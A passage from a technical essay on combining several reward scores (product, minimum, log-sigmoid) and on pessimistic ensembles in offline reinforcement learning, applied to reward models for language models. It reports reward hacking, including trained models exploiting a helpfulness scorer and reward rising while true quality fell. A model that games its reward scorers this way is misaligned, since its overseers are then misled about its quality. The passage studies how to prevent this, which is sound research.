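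With ten requirements, the product becomes less cautious. A reply that scores 0.9 on all ten gets a product of 0.35, while a reply that scores 1 on nine and 0.4 on the tenth gets 0.40, so the product ranks the second reply higher. If the scores are probabilities of passing independent yes-or-no checks, this ranking is right, because the second reply is more likely to pass all ten. If 0.9 instead means "accurate apart from a small slip", ten small slips seem better than one serious failure, and the minimum correctly ranks the first reply higher.

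The product also depends on how finely the developer divides the requirements. Splitting accuracy into correct names, correct dates and correct figures can replace one score of 0.9 with three, each 0.9, whose product is 0.73, even if the same replies fail all three checks. This doesn't affect the ranking of replies that are all scored on the same list and fail in the same proportions, but it gives accuracy more weight relative to harmlessness and lowers every score relative to a fixed threshold. The minimum, unlike the product, doesn't change when a requirement appears twice.

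The same trap awaits a developer who has several estimates of each requirement. If three scorers each rate harmlessness at 0.8, multiplying gives 0.51, a value that none of them supports. The estimates should first go through one of the rules from the previous section, to produce one score per requirement, and only those scores should go into the "and". (With the minimum at both stages the order makes no difference. For safety classifiers with a common threshold, it amounts to blocking whatever any of them flags.)

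### The learning signal

An operator that ranks finished replies well can still be a poor target for training. Training depends on how much the combined score changes when one input rises slightly, which is the derivative with respect to that input. The minimum has a derivative of 1 with respect to the lowest score and 0 with respect to the others. For the product of $a$ and $b$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$. If a reply scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.3 for accuracy, a small gain in accuracy raises the product by 0.9 times the gain, while a small gain in harmlessness raises it by 0.3 times the gain. The product thus favours improving the weaker score but, unlike the minimum, still rewards improving the stronger one.

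The Łukasiewicz t-norm has a derivative of 1 with respect to every score if the scores sum to more than $n-1$, and 0 otherwise. Van Krieken and colleagues show that if every combination of scores is equally likely, only one in $n!$ gives a nonzero derivative. That is half for two requirements, a sixth for three and about one in 3.6 million for ten. Real scores are not spread so evenly, but ten of them would still need an average above 0.9 before training could start.

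The minimum's on-off signal can also leave training stuck. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$, or $c$)", where all three truth values are adjustable and "or" takes the maximum. Starting from $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$, the first half has the lower value, so training raises $a$. Once $a$ passes 0.5, the second half, whose value is that of "not $a$", becomes the lower one, and training lowers $a$ again. Because $c$ never gets a signal, $a$ hovers around 0.5, even though setting $a$ and $c$ to 1 would satisfy the whole formula. Gradient descent found a full solution from 88.8% of random starting points. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict in a similar way, with the lowest score alternating between them.

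Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, tested all three operators in a system that learns small logic programs from examples, such as rules for even numbers or for who is whose uncle. Each rule had two conditions, and the operator served as the "and" between them. They ran each version 200 times on each of 20 problems, with different random starting weights, and counted the runs whose program was correct on new data. The average success rate was 84% with the product, 74% with the minimum and 46% with Łukasiewicz.

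Evans and Grefenstette write that the product consistently did better than the other two, which slightly overstates the result. The product beat the minimum on ten problems and tied with it on nine, which both solved in every run. On the remaining problem, a rule for multiples of five, the minimum succeeded in 35% of runs and the product in 14%. The experiment tested learning through the operator in tiny programs nine years ago, so we can't infer from it how language models will behave. But the result fits what we would expect from the derivatives, and *sLTN* (2026), on training neural networks with logical rules, still lists the minimum's sparse signal as a standard problem.

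The product, however, gives the worst replies almost no training signal. With ten requirements each scored at 0.3, the derivative for each is $0.3^9$, or about 0.00002. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues had this problem with a classifier whose rules multiply several truth values. During training, they added the sum of those values to the product, with a weight that started at 0.1 and shrank to zero by the end. Mean accuracy over 40 datasets rose from 73.5% to 76.9%.

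Taking logarithms is a more common remedy. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and its derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $1/a_i$, regardless of how many other scores there are or what their values are. A requirement scoring 0.3 therefore gets a signal of about 3.3, and one scoring 0.9 gets about 1.1. Adding logarithms also avoids products too small for a computer to represent, as *logLTN* (2023) notes.

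Unlike in these experiments, the training algorithm in reinforcement learning for language models usually receives only the combined score, not the scorers' derivatives. The problem with the minimum remains in another form. Suppose a model writes four replies to one prompt, all scoring 0.2 for harmlessness and scoring 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for accuracy. The minimum is 0.2 for all four, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others. The products range from 0.06 to 0.18, so training with the product still improves accuracy. On other prompts accuracy may be the lowest score, so training with the minimum eventually improves every requirement, but more slowly.

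Slower learning is sometimes desirable. If the prompt asks for help with a poison, a more accurate answer with the same harmlessness score is no improvement, and the minimum correctly gives no credit for it. The minimum also changes which scores are worth exploiting. If a reply has an accuracy score of 0.3, inflating its harmlessness score from 0.9 to 1.0 raises the product from 0.27 to 0.30 but leaves the minimum at 0.30. Optimization can increase the minimum only by raising the lowest score, so the scorer for the hardest requirement has to withstand most of the optimization pressure.

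### Between the average and the minimum

Some rules favour the weakest requirement without giving it the whole signal. One that van Krieken and colleagues consider promising measures how far each score falls short of 1:

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-a_i)^2}$$

This rule gives 0.5 for scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and 0.6 for two scores of 0.6. For the first pair, its derivative is 0.1 with respect to the high score and 0.7 with respect to the low one. It gives 0.9 for ten scores of 0.9 and 0.81 for the reply with nine perfect scores and one of 0.4, so unlike the product, it ranks ten small slips above one serious failure. Replacing the square and the root with a higher power and its root moves the result towards the lowest score. The rule isn't a t-norm, though. A reply with nine perfect scores and one of zero still gets 0.68, which would be unacceptable if the zero were for harmlessness.

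Another approach passes each score through a curve that flattens as the score rises, then adds the results, so an extra point raises the total most when it goes to the lowest score. Benjamin Smith, Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas proposed functions of this kind, called soft maximin, for reinforcement learning with several objectives. They started from loss aversion, so their functions penalize losses more than they reward equal gains. The soft minimum from the previous section has a similar effect. With $\beta = 0.2$ and scores of 0.9 and 0.3, it gives 95% of the signal to the lower score. Both methods require someone to choose the curve or the coefficient, and that choice determines how large a loss in harmlessness a gain in helpfulness can offset.

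### A product "and" for reward models

For reward models trained on preference pairs, the probabilities themselves can supply the curve. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, starts by defining what it means for a response to be good. A response $y$ is good on requirement $i$ if a rater would prefer it, on that requirement, to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model this has probability

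$$p_i = \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of the reference. If the judgements on different requirements are independent, the probability that the response is good on all of them is the product of the $p_i$. Its logarithm is the proposed training score:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The logarithm follows from the training objective. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u/\lambda}$, where $\pi_0$ is again the starting model. Putting in the formula for $u$ turns this into

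$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \Big(\prod_i p_i\Big)^{1/\lambda}$$

When $\lambda = 1$, this is Bayes' rule, and the trained model samples from the starting model's distribution conditioned on the response being good on every requirement. A smaller $\lambda$ favours good responses more strongly. Taking the logarithm doesn't affect best-of-n, because the product and its logarithm rank responses in the same order.

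Adding the raw scores can rank the replies differently. If the lopsided reply's scores of 0.9 and 0.3 in the table are probabilities of beating the reference, its raw scores relative to the reference are 2.20 and −0.85, which sum to 1.35. The balanced reply, with 0.6 and 0.6, has raw scores of 0.41 each, which sum to 0.81. With $\lambda = 1$, training on the raw sum multiplies the lopsided reply's probability relative to the balanced one's by 1.7, whereas training on $u$ divides it by 1.33.

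The difference arises at high scores. Moving from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference adds 2.3 points to the raw score, enough to make a response ten times as likely when $\lambda = 1$. With the transformed score, the response becomes only 1.01 times as likely. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can distinguish two such responses, so the raw score would reward differences that are mostly noise. Far below the reference, however, the transformed score is almost a straight line. A reply that is 4 points short on both requirements scores −8.04, and one that is 6 points short on one and 2 on the other scores −8.13. When replies fail both requirements, this "and" therefore lets a smaller shortfall on one offset a larger shortfall on the other nearly point for point.

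The independence assumption allows helpful responses to be less harmless on the whole. It requires only that, for a fixed prompt and response, a rater's verdict on helpfulness reveals nothing further about the verdict on harmlessness. Lenient raters who approve of most things would break the assumption, and the true probability would then lie above the product, towards the minimum. If raters were split between those who value frankness and those who value caution, it would lie below the product, towards the Łukasiewicz value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models cannot show whether the assumption holds, because each one estimates only its own requirement.

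### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters. The training data was half of two Anthropic datasets with 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. They optimised a small version of Google's PaLM 2 against the combined scores, using best-of-n with up to 191 draws and reinforcement learning over 20,000 steps with a range of KL penalties. They compared their method with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weightings. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model rated it above the starting model's median response on both requirements.

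The transformed sum won more often under both methods, even close to the starting model. There was little exploitation there, so Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to the sum acting as an "and", which rewards responses that meet both requirements. Further from the starting model, the weighted sum got worse while the transformed sum held up. Training on the weighted sum had pushed the model towards extremely high harmlessness scores. Keeping the helpfulness score up as well led the model to exploit the helpfulness scorer more than it did when trained on helpfulness alone.

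The larger reward model that judged these wins was trained on the same preference data as the two it was checking, so anything the data wrongly favoured still counted as quality. Wang and colleagues also did not compare their rule with taking the minimum score. Their results therefore favour a product "and" over a weighted sum, but do not show which form of "and" is best.

The reference response, rather than a set of weights, determines the balance between requirements. A low reference for helpfulness makes that requirement easy to satisfy, and training then concentrates on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues used the starting model's median response for both requirements in best-of-n, and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning. When they trained on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying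 the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse. The method requires developers to estimate a reference score for every prompt.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, later tested the log-sigmoid on a single reward and found it much less effective. They trained Gemma2-2B and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with the starting model's, correcting for length. The trained model won 0.1% of comparisons when trained on the raw reward and 47.6% when trained with the log-sigmoid and a reference at the 85th percentile. The log-sigmoid therefore prevented collapse but left the model no better than before training. During training, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell.

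Their own method won 70.8%. It uses the probability $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, without the logarithm, and averages it over ten reference responses. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have both an upper and a lower limit, because very large values destabilise the part of the algorithm that predicts future reward. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. The two methods also differ in their references, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm. The KL penalty was also weak, at 0.005. In a separate run with the raw reward, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate.

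Extending Fu and colleagues' method to several requirements would mean multiplying the probabilities without taking the logarithm. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1 but brings back the weak signal for replies that fail several requirements. They trained on one reward at a time, so their results don't show which of the two problems is worse.

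## Setting how pessimistic to be: results from offline reinforcement learning

Much of what researchers know about tuning pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. For example, a hospital might use old patient files to learn a better dosing rule without experimenting on patients. As when a language model is trained against a reward model, the search reaches options that the data never covered. Most of the experiments use simulated robots, so researchers can run the finished agent and measure its true reward instead of relying on a gold model.

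Each entry in the record contains a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ that followed and the next state $s'$. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function $Q(s,a)$ from these entries. The value function estimates the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less, because a reward $k$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is often 0.99.

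### How overestimates compound

A single entry shows one reward, not the total that follows. The usual method fills the gap with the value function's own estimate for the next state, and trains $Q(s,a)$ to match the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including actions that the record doesn't contain. The value function has to extrapolate for those actions, and no data corrects an estimate that is too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the starkest case, a plain table of values in which an unrecorded action keeps its random initial value and the maximum selects that action if the value happens to be high. Neural networks have a subtler form of the same problem. Their errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar actions, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026)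 explains, and a changing policy keeps requiring value estimates for those actions.

The inflated value then enters the target for the state before. Suppose every reward is zero, each state offers ten actions, and each estimate has a fresh, independent error with a standard deviation of one. At the last decision, the highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 too high on average, as in the ten-response example at the start. One step earlier, every action's target already contains $0.99 \times 1.54$, and the maximum adds another 1.54, for a total of 3.06. After $k$ steps the overestimate is

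$$1.54\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1})$$

which is 14.7 for ten steps and approaches 154 for very long sequences, although the true value is zero throughout.

An online agent would try the overrated action, receive less reward than it expected and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't test the action. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, notes that overestimates can even help an online agent explore, though they can also make a network's weights explode.

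### The minimum of two value functions

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, studied robots whose actions are continuous, such as the force on each joint. A program can't list every possible force to find the maximum, so a second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the value function rates highly. The value function in such a system is known as the critic. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that training the actor this way also produces overestimates, under some basic assumptions. Their method, TD3, trains two critics and gives both the same target:

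$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s',\ \pi(s') + \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\pi(s')$ is the actor's choice and $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise, which keeps the target from depending on a narrow peak in the critics' estimates. TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' errors can shrink first.

Taking the minimum tends to make values too low. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to making them too high, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't pass their errors back to earlier states. But the policy can also miss a good action this way, just as taking the minimum of several scores can cause a good response to be missed.

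TD3 matched or beat all six alternatives on six of seven simulated control tasks, with ten runs of a million steps each. Removing the minimum and keeping the rest of the method isolates its contribution. The scores are total rewards on four of the tasks:

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |

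Taking the minimum of two critics raised the reward almost fivefold on Ant and lowered it slightly on HalfCheetah. In all these runs the agent collected its own data and could correct its mistakes, so they don't show whether two critics are enough offline.

### From two networks to five hundred

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested how far the minimum alone could go. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), which also uses two critics and adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. Their version, SAC-N, changes the two to $N$:

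$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a') - \kappa \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big)$$

The $\kappa$ term is the bonus for variety. The actor maximises the same combination of minimum and bonus, so pessimism affects both the critics' training and the choice of action.

The experiments used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data, including 18 datasets from three simulated robots that run or hop. The recordings range from random movements to expert ones. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The hopper-medium dataset comes from a policy about a third as good as the expert.

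| Method | Critics | Average of 18 datasets | hopper-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | none | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| SAC | 2 | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| CQL | 2 | 73.7 | 61.9 |
| SAC-N | 10 to 500 | 84.5 | 100.3 |
| EDAC | 10 to 50 | 85.2 | 101.6 |

Taking the minimum of only two critics did much worse offline than simply copying the recorded actions, but with enough critics it beat conservative Q-learning (CQL), the strongest earlier method in An and colleagues' comparison. CQL lowers the values of actions that the policy favours relative to those of the recorded actions. EDAC is An and colleagues' refinement of SAC-N.

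The number of critics needed varied widely. SAC-N used 10 for the halfcheetah robot, 20 for walker2d (100 for its expert data), and 200 to 500 for the hopper datasets. Five or fewer sufficed on the datasets that contain an agent's whole training history, though An and colleagues used larger ensembles there to keep the settings consistent. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the need for a large ensemble as a weakness of SAC-N.

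Adding more critics didn't work in every case. In a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, with only 5,000 recorded steps from human demonstrations, SAC-N with 100 critics scored 9.5, while copying the demonstrations scored 25.8.

### The number of members as a control

For the minimum, the number of members does the job of a coefficient. Let each member's score be

$$s_j = \mu + \sigma z_j$$

where $\mu$ is the value around which the members scatter, $\sigma$ is their spread, and the $z_j$ are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation one. The minimum of the scores is $\mu + \sigma \min_j z_j$. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the expected minimum of the $z_j$ is the negative of their expected maximum. Calling that maximum $c(N)$ gives

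$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_j s_j\Big] = \mu - c(N)\,\sigma, \qquad c(N) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, N \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{N-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ the probability of a value below $z$. The integrand contains the density of the largest of $N$ draws: any of the $N$ can be the largest, and the other $N-1$ must lie below it. For two members the integral is exactly $1/\sqrt{\pi}$.

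| Members $N$ | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c(N)$ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 3.04 |

On average, taking the minimum of five scores is like subtracting 1.16 standard deviations from the mean. An and colleagues use an approximation to $c(N)$ that is close for large ensembles but gives 0.60 instead of 0.56 for two members.

The penalty grows slowly. For any positive $t$,

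$$e^{t\,c(N)} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max_j z_j}\big] \le \sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t z_j}\big] = N e^{t^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest term can't exceed the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms gives $c(N) \le (\log N)/t + t/2$, and the best choice, $t = \sqrt{2\log N}$, gives

$$c(N) \le \sqrt{2 \log N}$$

Going from 2 to 10 ensemble members adds about one standard deviation of pessimism. Going from 10 to 500 adds another one and a half but requires 490 more networks, and a penalty of four standard deviations would take nearly 20,000 members. A method that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation can apply that same penalty by setting the multiple to four.

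Correlated errors weaken the control further, because taking the minimum lowers the score only to the extent that members' errors differ. If every pair of members has errors with a correlation of 0.8, the part of the error specific to each member has a standard deviation $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45, times that of the total error. Taking the minimum of 500 such members lowers the score about as much as taking the minimum of seven independent ones.

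Why then did hopper need hundreds? From 200 to 500 members, $c(N)$ rises by only 0.29. But a value function applies the penalty at every step. If the spread is $\sigma$ everywhere, the penalties along a long path add up to

$$c(N)\,\sigma\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{c(N)\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra 0.29 becomes 29 standard deviations. Compounding magnifies small changes in pessimism just as it magnifies small overestimates.

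### Members that disagree away from the data

An and colleagues found another reason for hopper's large ensembles. The critics agreed on recorded actions, as training requires, but they also tended to change in the same way when the action changed. Near a recorded action $a$, moving a distance $k$ in direction $w$ changes critic $j$'s estimate by roughly $k\,\langle w, \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\rangle$, where the gradient $\nabla_a Q_j$ shows how the estimate responds to each part of the action. The variance among the critics is therefore

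$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big(Q_j(s, a + kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^{\mathsf T}\, \mathrm{Var}_j\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\, w$$

If the gradients point almost the same way, the critics give similar values to new actions in some direction, even though none of them was trained on data there. Taking the minimum then barely penalises those actions.

EDAC, short for ensemble-diversified actor-critic, pushes the gradients apart. It keeps SAC-N's target and adds a term to the critics' loss:

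$$\frac{\eta}{N-1} \sum_{i \ne j} \big\langle \nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\ \nabla_a Q_j(s,a) \big\rangle$$

Every gradient is scaled to length one, so the inner product of two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The term therefore rewards critics that give similar values to a recorded action but different values to nearby actions.

On hopper-medium with 50 critics, the score was 7.3 with $\eta = 0$ and 101.6 with $\eta = 1$. The number of critics was the same, so $c(N)$ stayed at 2.25, and the improvement came from the spread $\sigma$ that it multiplies. EDAC used 50 critics on every hopper dataset, while SAC-N used 200 to 500. On walker2d's expert data, EDAC used 10 critics instead of 100. The tenfold reduction in networks that An and colleagues highlight comes from cases like these. On halfcheetah, both methods used 10 critics. EDAC also raised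 the score on the pen task with human demonstrations from 9.5 to 52.1.

More disagreement among the critics can make the agent perform worse. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 5 cut the score on one hopper dataset, medium-replay, from 101.0 to 20.6. On walker2d's expert data, An and colleagues also tried rewarding disagreement about the recorded actions. At the strongest setting, the critics' standard deviation was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, and the agent earned a reward of 368. EDAC's critics had standard deviations of 1.2 and 10.5, and its agent earned 5,236. A penalty can steer the agent away from bad options only if it is much larger on them than on good ones, so the average level of disagreement is a poor measure of an ensemble's usefulness.

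### Uncertainty about later steps

TD3, SAC-N and EDAC all compute one pessimistic target and train every critic on it. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this makes the critics' disagreement a poor measure of uncertainty. Suppose an action is familiar but leads, three steps later, into a region without data. If each critic trains on its own estimates, the critics' different values for that region propagate back to the first action, and their spread there is wide. A shared target combines those values into one number before the critics train on it. The uncertainty lowers that number, but because every critic fits the same number, their spread reflects only how differently they extrapolate over one step.

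Ghasemipour and colleagues work this out exactly for infinitely wide networks with a fixed policy, where pessimism means subtracting one standard deviation from the mean. Their result uses a matrix $C$, which records how strongly each next-state estimate depends on the target at each recorded point. After many rounds of training, information has flowed back through

$$B = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$$

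Let $d$ be the vector of one-step differences that come from a critic's random starting weights. The penalties are then

$$\text{independent targets: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Bd)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared targets: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]}$$

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. A square root cannot be negative, so independent targets always lower the value or leave it unchanged. With shared targets, the root comes first and $B$ can have negative entries, since raising a network's estimate at one point may lower its extrapolation at another. Suppose one row of $B$ has weights of 1 and −0.5, and the two differences are uncorrelated with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The independent penalty is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = 2.24$. The shared penalty is $1 - 2 = -1$, which raises the estimate by one point because of uncertainty.

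To see whether this happens outside hand-picked cases, they generated 1,000 small random problems with linear value functions and discarded those in which the calculation could diverge. In 221 problems, the supposed penalty was a bonus for at least one state and action. The flaw doesn't always do damage, though. In another toy problem, where an agent moves along a line with a gap in the data, shared targets gave lower bounds close to those from independent targets.

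Their own method, MSG, trains each critic separately and brings in pessimism only when it updates the policy:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a'), \qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q(s,a) - k\,\mathrm{sd}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\bar Q$ and $\mathrm{sd}$ are the mean and standard deviation across critics, and $k$ is 4 or 8 in the main experiments. MSG can also add a weak version of CQL's penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this useful when the data cover only a narrow range of behaviour, because an ensemble trained without examples of bad actions has little basis for predicting how bad they would be.

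The hardest tests were D4RL's antmaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze from recordings of other journeys and receives a reward only at the goal. The table compares MSG with the published scores of implicit Q-learning (IQL), a strong method that avoids evaluating actions that don't appear in the recordings.

| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
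|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely on the antmaze tasks, although their code differed from MSG's by two lines. They failed with 4 critics and with 64, whether they used the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Results on the walking and hopping robots were mixed. Going from 4 to 64 critics made the shared minimum much worse on 7 of 12 datasets and left MSG's results unchanged. (With 4 critics, the shared minimum is level with MSG according to the main text but far below it according to the appendix.) Yet An and colleagues got excellent scores on the same robots with SAC-N, which also uses a shared minimum, after tuning the number of critics. Shared targets seem workable but fragile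 on these easier tasks.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that use less compute because the critics share most of their weights. These were competitive on the walking and hopping robots but unreliable in the mazes.

MSG's values of $k$ are far beyond what taking a minimum can produce. The lowest of $N$ scores lies at most $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations below their mean. (If it lies a distance $D$ below, the others must together lie $D$ above, which makes the variance at least $D^2/(N-1)$.) For four critics the limit is 1.73, so subtracting four standard deviations always gives a value below every critic's estimate. Subtracting eight exceeds even the limit for 64 critics, 7.94. The resulting value is a tuned deterrent, justified by the score in the simulator.

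### What the penalty has to cover

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a guarantee for pessimism that doesn't require the record to cover every action. The one-step version is short. Let $q(a)$ be the true value of an action, $\hat q(a)$ its estimate and $\Gamma(a)$ a penalty. The condition is that the penalty covers the true error for every action:

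$$|\hat q(a) - q(a)| \le \Gamma(a)$$

The pessimistic score $L(a) = \hat q(a) - \Gamma(a)$ is then never above $q(a)$ and never more than $2\Gamma(a)$ below it. By the opening section's argument, if no score is an overestimate, choosing the action with the highest score loses at most the amount by which the best action $a^*$ is underrated. That amount is at most $2\Gamma(a^*)$ here, whereas taking the minimum of several scores gave no such limit.

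The bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best action. An agent that picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest estimate can lose as much as $\Gamma(a^*) + \Gamma(\hat a)$, and the second term may be very large because overrated actions are often poorly known ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses this contrast to motivate pessimism. Suppose action A has an estimate of 0.8 with a penalty of 0.1, and action B has an estimate of 0.9 with a penalty of 0.6. The pessimistic scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so the agent takes A. It loses nothing if A is the better action, but if B is better, it could lose as much as 0.8, since B could be worth 1.5 and A only 0.7. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data even where their true value is high.

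For decisions over $H$ steps, Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty from the estimate at each step. They split the agent's loss into errors along its own path, errors along the best policy's path, and a term that disappears if the agent maximises its own estimates. Once the penalty covers the error, each step's value can only be too low, by between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. Errors along the agent's own path then cannot add to the loss, which leaves

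$$\text{loss} \le 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\big]$$

where the expectation follows the path of the best policy $\pi^*$. The record needs to cover that path well and can be sparse elsewhere. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues construct a penalty that meets the condition. They prove that no method can do better, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

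The condition is demanding because the penalty must cover the error at all states and actions at once, with probability $1-\xi$ for a chosen small $\xi$ (*The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). A penalty that is too small voids the guarantee, and doubling one that is already large enough doubles the bound. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which studies how to choose medical treatments from past data, reports simulations with the penalty multiplied by constants from 0 to 10, where the results of Jin and colleagues' method depended heavily on the constant. The test was a one-step problem, so the sensitivity doesn't come from compounding over multiple steps alone.

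An ensemble's standard deviation doesn't meet the condition by itself. If five members all rate an option about 2 points too high and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the multiplier would have to be about 40 to cover the error, and no one could tell that from the five scores.

### Too much pessimism, or pessimism in the wrong place

Adding members to a method that is already cautious can hurt performance. When An and colleagues raised CQL's number of critics from 2 to 100, its score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 to 43.7. *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to keep the protection while losing less performance. It builds targets from several recorded rewards in a row, which reduces the learned policy's influence on the estimates. The paper reports high performance on 22 of 29 D4RL tasks, even with a small conservative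 penalty, where ordinary CQL did worse. When agents switched from offline training to learning by acting, those trained with CQL lost more performance the larger their penalty had been, while the new method's values rose gradually.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, question whether the amount of pessimism is the right concern. Subtracting ten points from every action in a state doesn't change which action is best, but subtracting half a point from only the best action can. They study problems with a symmetry, such as a robot arm reaching for a target. If the whole scene rotates, the best movement rotates with it. When the data cover some directions better than others, the penalty is uneven and the value function loses the symmetry. They prove that a mildly pessimistic value function without the symmetry can generalise worse than an extremely pessimistic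 one that has it. Their experiments with a simulated arm support restoring the symmetry while extracting the policy, by requiring consistent behaviour across rotated copies of the data, rather than just adding the copies to the training set.

Their proof concerns symmetric control problems, but a similar problem could plausibly arise in language. Two equally good answers may differ in dialect or length. If the training comparisons contain few answers of one kind, the ensemble members will disagree more about that kind, and a pessimistic rule will give it lower scores even though it is just as good. A developer can check for this by comparing how much the penalty lowers the scores of different kinds of good answers.

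### From value functions to reward models

A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons is in much the same position as an offline critic. The language model keeps producing new responses, but nothing corrects an inflated score unless someone rates them. The one-step guarantee therefore applies, with responses in place of actions. If the penalty is at least as large as the reward models' true error on every response the search can reach, the loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best response.

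Compounding does not carry over to reward models, because each finished response is scored once and that score doesn't become the target for another reward model. Going from 200 to 500 members could lower a long-run value by 29 standard deviations, but it lowers a response's score by 0.29 standard deviations. The 500 critics used for Hopper therefore don't justify using hundreds of reward models, and MSG's multipliers of 4 and 8 don't indicate the right multiplier for reward models. The compute required also differs, because An and colleagues' critics were so small that going from 2 to 500 only about doubled the training time, whereas reward models can have billions of parameters.

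Ghasemipour and colleagues' objection to shared targets also doesn't apply to reward models in its original form, because reward models don't train on their own estimates of later steps. A weaker version still applies, because members that learn from the same comparisons all fit the same labels, including the wrong ones, so their spread doesn't reflect errors in the labels. The original problem can return in reinforcement learning methods for language models that also train a value function to predict the final score from an unfinished response, since that function may learn partly from its own predictions at later points in the response.

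With five reward models, taking the minimum score amounts to subtracting about 1.16 standard deviations from the mean, close to the one standard deviation that Eisenstein and colleagues tried. Adding a sixth or seventh model makes the score only slightly more pessimistic. Raising the multiplier on the standard deviation takes less compute, and EDAC's results suggest that making the models disagree on unfamiliar responses can achieve more than either change.

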